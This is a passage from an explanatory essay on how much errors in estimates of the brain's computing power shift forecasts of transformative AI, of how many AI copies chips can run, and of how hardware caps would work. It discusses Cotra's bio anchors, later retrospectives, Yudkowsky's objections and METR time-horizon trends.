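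Fast growth is one reason to think a tenfold error hardly matters. Another is that the other numbers in the forecast are even less certain. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and her range for it runs from one second to a billion seconds. The medians for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, which would take more than four years to cover even at growth of 15 times a year.

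Her adjustment to the lifetime anchor has a similar problem, because she chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily" and gave it a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. If the brain estimate adds an independent error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1 orders of magnitude. An error of two orders of magnitude raises it only to 5.4. Measuring the brain more accurately would therefore hardly narrow the forecast. But if the brain estimate turned out to be ten times too low, correcting it would still shift the middle of the forecast by a factor of ten.

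Comparing Grok 4 with Cotra's medium-horizon anchor shows how much such an error would matter today. Matching Grok 4's training run with 2020 algorithms would take about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 5.4 orders of magnitude below the anchor's 3 × 10³⁴. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it will close that gap in 4.6 years, around the start of 2030. If the brain estimate is ten times too low, the date moves to mid-2031, and if it is 100 times too low, to early 2033. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the anchor is right or the growth will last.

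### What retrospectives blame

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) regards Cotra's 2050 date as about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the observed figure was about 3. Because of this and smaller errors in other inputs, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

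Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on broad abilities. Researchers later found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task, and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

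An error in the growth rate shifts a forecast more than an error in the requirement, because it compounds every year. Suppose developers have to cross twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap Astral Codex Ten describes. This takes 21.6 years at 3.6 times a year and 11.7 years at 10.7 times, a difference of about ten years. A tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by 1.7 years at the faster rate, even after it passes through the neural network anchors.

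Others had noticed that the forecast depended heavily on a few growth rates. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mostly reflected an assumption that chips would keep improving, and questioned the algorithmic estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for some of these rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

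Tom Davidson published an updated model in 2023 that allowed AI to speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion. This agreement is weak confirmation, since current opinion could also be wrong. Comparing assumed growth with measured growth provides better evidence, because it doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives.

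Astral Codex Ten also says that the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Using only the brain estimate with a medium horizon gives almost the same date as using all six. An error in the brain estimate wouldn't cancel out in this way, since it would move most of the anchors in the same direction, but it would still affect the forecast less than the error in algorithmic progress did.

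### Yudkowsky's objection to brain-based forecasts

Yudkowsky thinks that even a perfect measurement of the brain would not help forecast AI. In his view, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph but don't know the other two. The brain is a single example of how much computing power a mind takes, and evolution built it with methods very different from an engineer's.

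In 1988, Moravec forecast that supercomputers would reach his earlier estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹³ calculations per second, by about 2010. They did, but strong AI didn't follow.

Yudkowsky compares this kind of forecast to predicting that AI would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. We can see that this prediction would be silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks a forecast based on operations would look just as silly if we knew how differently brains and chips use operations.

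He also expects the brain estimate to be too high, partly because a precise machine can easily imitate a noisy one, while the reverse is difficult. Adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses than a chip needs transistors, because synapses are noisy. A chip can also do billions of sequential steps per second, while a neuron can do only a few hundred. He is confident that a good enough programmer could therefore build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain, but he doesn't estimate how many fewer, so we can't use his argument to correct the forecast by a specific factor.

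Cotra's model allowed the compute requirement to fall as algorithms improved. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would find a different approach, not just a more efficient version of the one she described. He also thought her rate of progress implied, implausibly, that the methods of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

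Epoch AI suggests reading Cotra's date as a "soft upper bound". Training one huge model is an unusually brute-force method, so if it would work by 2050, a cleverer method could work sooner. Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against that reading, because new methods would only make the date earlier.

So far, progress has come mostly from larger versions of the existing approach, and according to Astral Codex Ten, no new approach has been big enough to invalidate the forecasting model. If current forecasts are correct, Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, but the new approach he expected hasn't been the reason. Computing power also deserves more attention than his comparison with watts suggests, because more training compute has reliably produced better models. That trend is useful for extrapolating from one AI model to the next, but it doesn't imply that anything special happens at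 the brain's FLOP/s.

### If growth slows

The case for ignoring a tenfold error depends on training compute continuing to grow fast. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, and developers can't lengthen them forever. Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that training compute grew 4.8 times a year, but would have grown only 3.2 times a year if every run had lasted one year. At the slower rate, a tenfold error equals 2.0 years of growth. The 90% interval for that rate, 2.3 to 4.3 times a year, gives a range of 1.6 to 2.8 years.

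Leading AI companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their share may be so large that their growth depends more on how many chips the world produces. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026). If training compute grew at that rate, a tenfold error would shift a forecast by 2.5 years and a hundredfold error by 5 years. Faster production would take much more money, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

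Growth in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, could slow sooner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic suggested in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace for only one or two more years before they reached the limits of their hardware.

If compute growth slows, underestimating the training requirement can also shift the arrival date more than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose training compute grows fivefold each year until the largest run reaches 10²⁹ FLOP, then doubles only every two years. If the best estimate of the requirement is 10²⁹ FLOP, AI arrives 1.4 years earlier than forecast if the true requirement is 10²⁸, but 6.6 years later if it is 10³⁰. The delay depends on how fast compute grows between the estimated and true requirements, so using today's growth rate understates it if growth slows in that range.

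Better algorithms would reduce this effect. If hardware stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a tenfold error would shift a forecast by 2.1 years. But researchers use computing power to test new algorithms, so progress in algorithms might slow as well.

### How many copies, and at what price

An error in the brain estimate matters much more for forecasts of how many AI systems a given stock of chips can run. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the H100's peak FP8 rate of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is 3 × 10²¹ operations per second. If each AI system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the data centre has enough arithmetic for 3 million of them. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it has enough for 30 million, and at 10¹⁷ for only 30,000.

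An error of ten or a hundred times carries over in full to an estimate of how many people's work one data centre can do, whereas in a forecast of dates a logarithm shrinks it. Someone planning for the effects of AI on jobs would want to know whether that number is 30,000 or 30 million. The real number would also depend on memory.

The cost of each copy changes by the same factor. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, enough V100s would have cost $100,000, or about $2.85 an hour over four years of continuous use. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they would have cost $10 million, or $285 an hour. Electricity and other equipment would add to both figures, but the lower hourly cost is less than that of most workers in rich countries, and the higher one is more than that of nearly all of them.

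Growth in compute also offsets this error more slowly. Much of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute comes from higher spending, which doesn't make a copy cheaper to run. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, a copy that costs ten times too much takes 8.3 years to become affordable, and one that costs 100 times too much takes 16.6. More efficient software would shorten these waits, but a hundredfold error that delays training by less than three years could delay widespread use much longer.

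### If a rule caps hardware

A legal limit on computing power would make the brain estimate matter even more, because computing power couldn't grow past the limit to make up for an error. Suppose anyone without a licence could own up to 100 H100s, which together perform 2 × 10¹⁷ FP8 operations per second. That is enough arithmetic to run 200 systems as capable as a person if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, two if each needs 10¹⁷, and none if each needs 10¹⁸.

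A cap on training compute would have the same problem. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a training run ten times as large as a human lifetime of computation if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only a tenth as large if it runs at 10¹⁷. Even in the second case, if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would make up the missing factor of ten in about two years, so the people setting the limit would have to keep lowering it.

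If a rule limited only FP16 operations per second, owners of Rubin GPUs could run almost nine times as many operations per second by switching to NVFP4. A regulator could avoid this by using whichever format gives the highest result, as the US export formula does.

### What forecasters use now

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do, without reference to the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

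A forecaster who uses these figures still has to choose a time-horizon threshold. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI could start to seriously speed up its own development once its time horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. By the same delay formula, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast by 3.3 doublings, which is about 10 months at METR's rate and 13 to 15 months at the rate AI Futures used.

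METR considers its time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so anyone forecasting for tasks that take weeks has to extrapolate. A model that does well on METR's tasks may also do worse on the messier projects of a real job. Epoch AI therefore compares the time horizon with other measures, such as an index that combines several mathematics tests.

Forecasters also look at how much AI speeds up programmers' work, because faster programming could speed up AI research. Revenue is another useful sign. Epoch AI says that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. If their revenue stopped growing, training compute would probably grow more slowly, and any remaining error in the estimated compute requirement would shift a forecast by more years.
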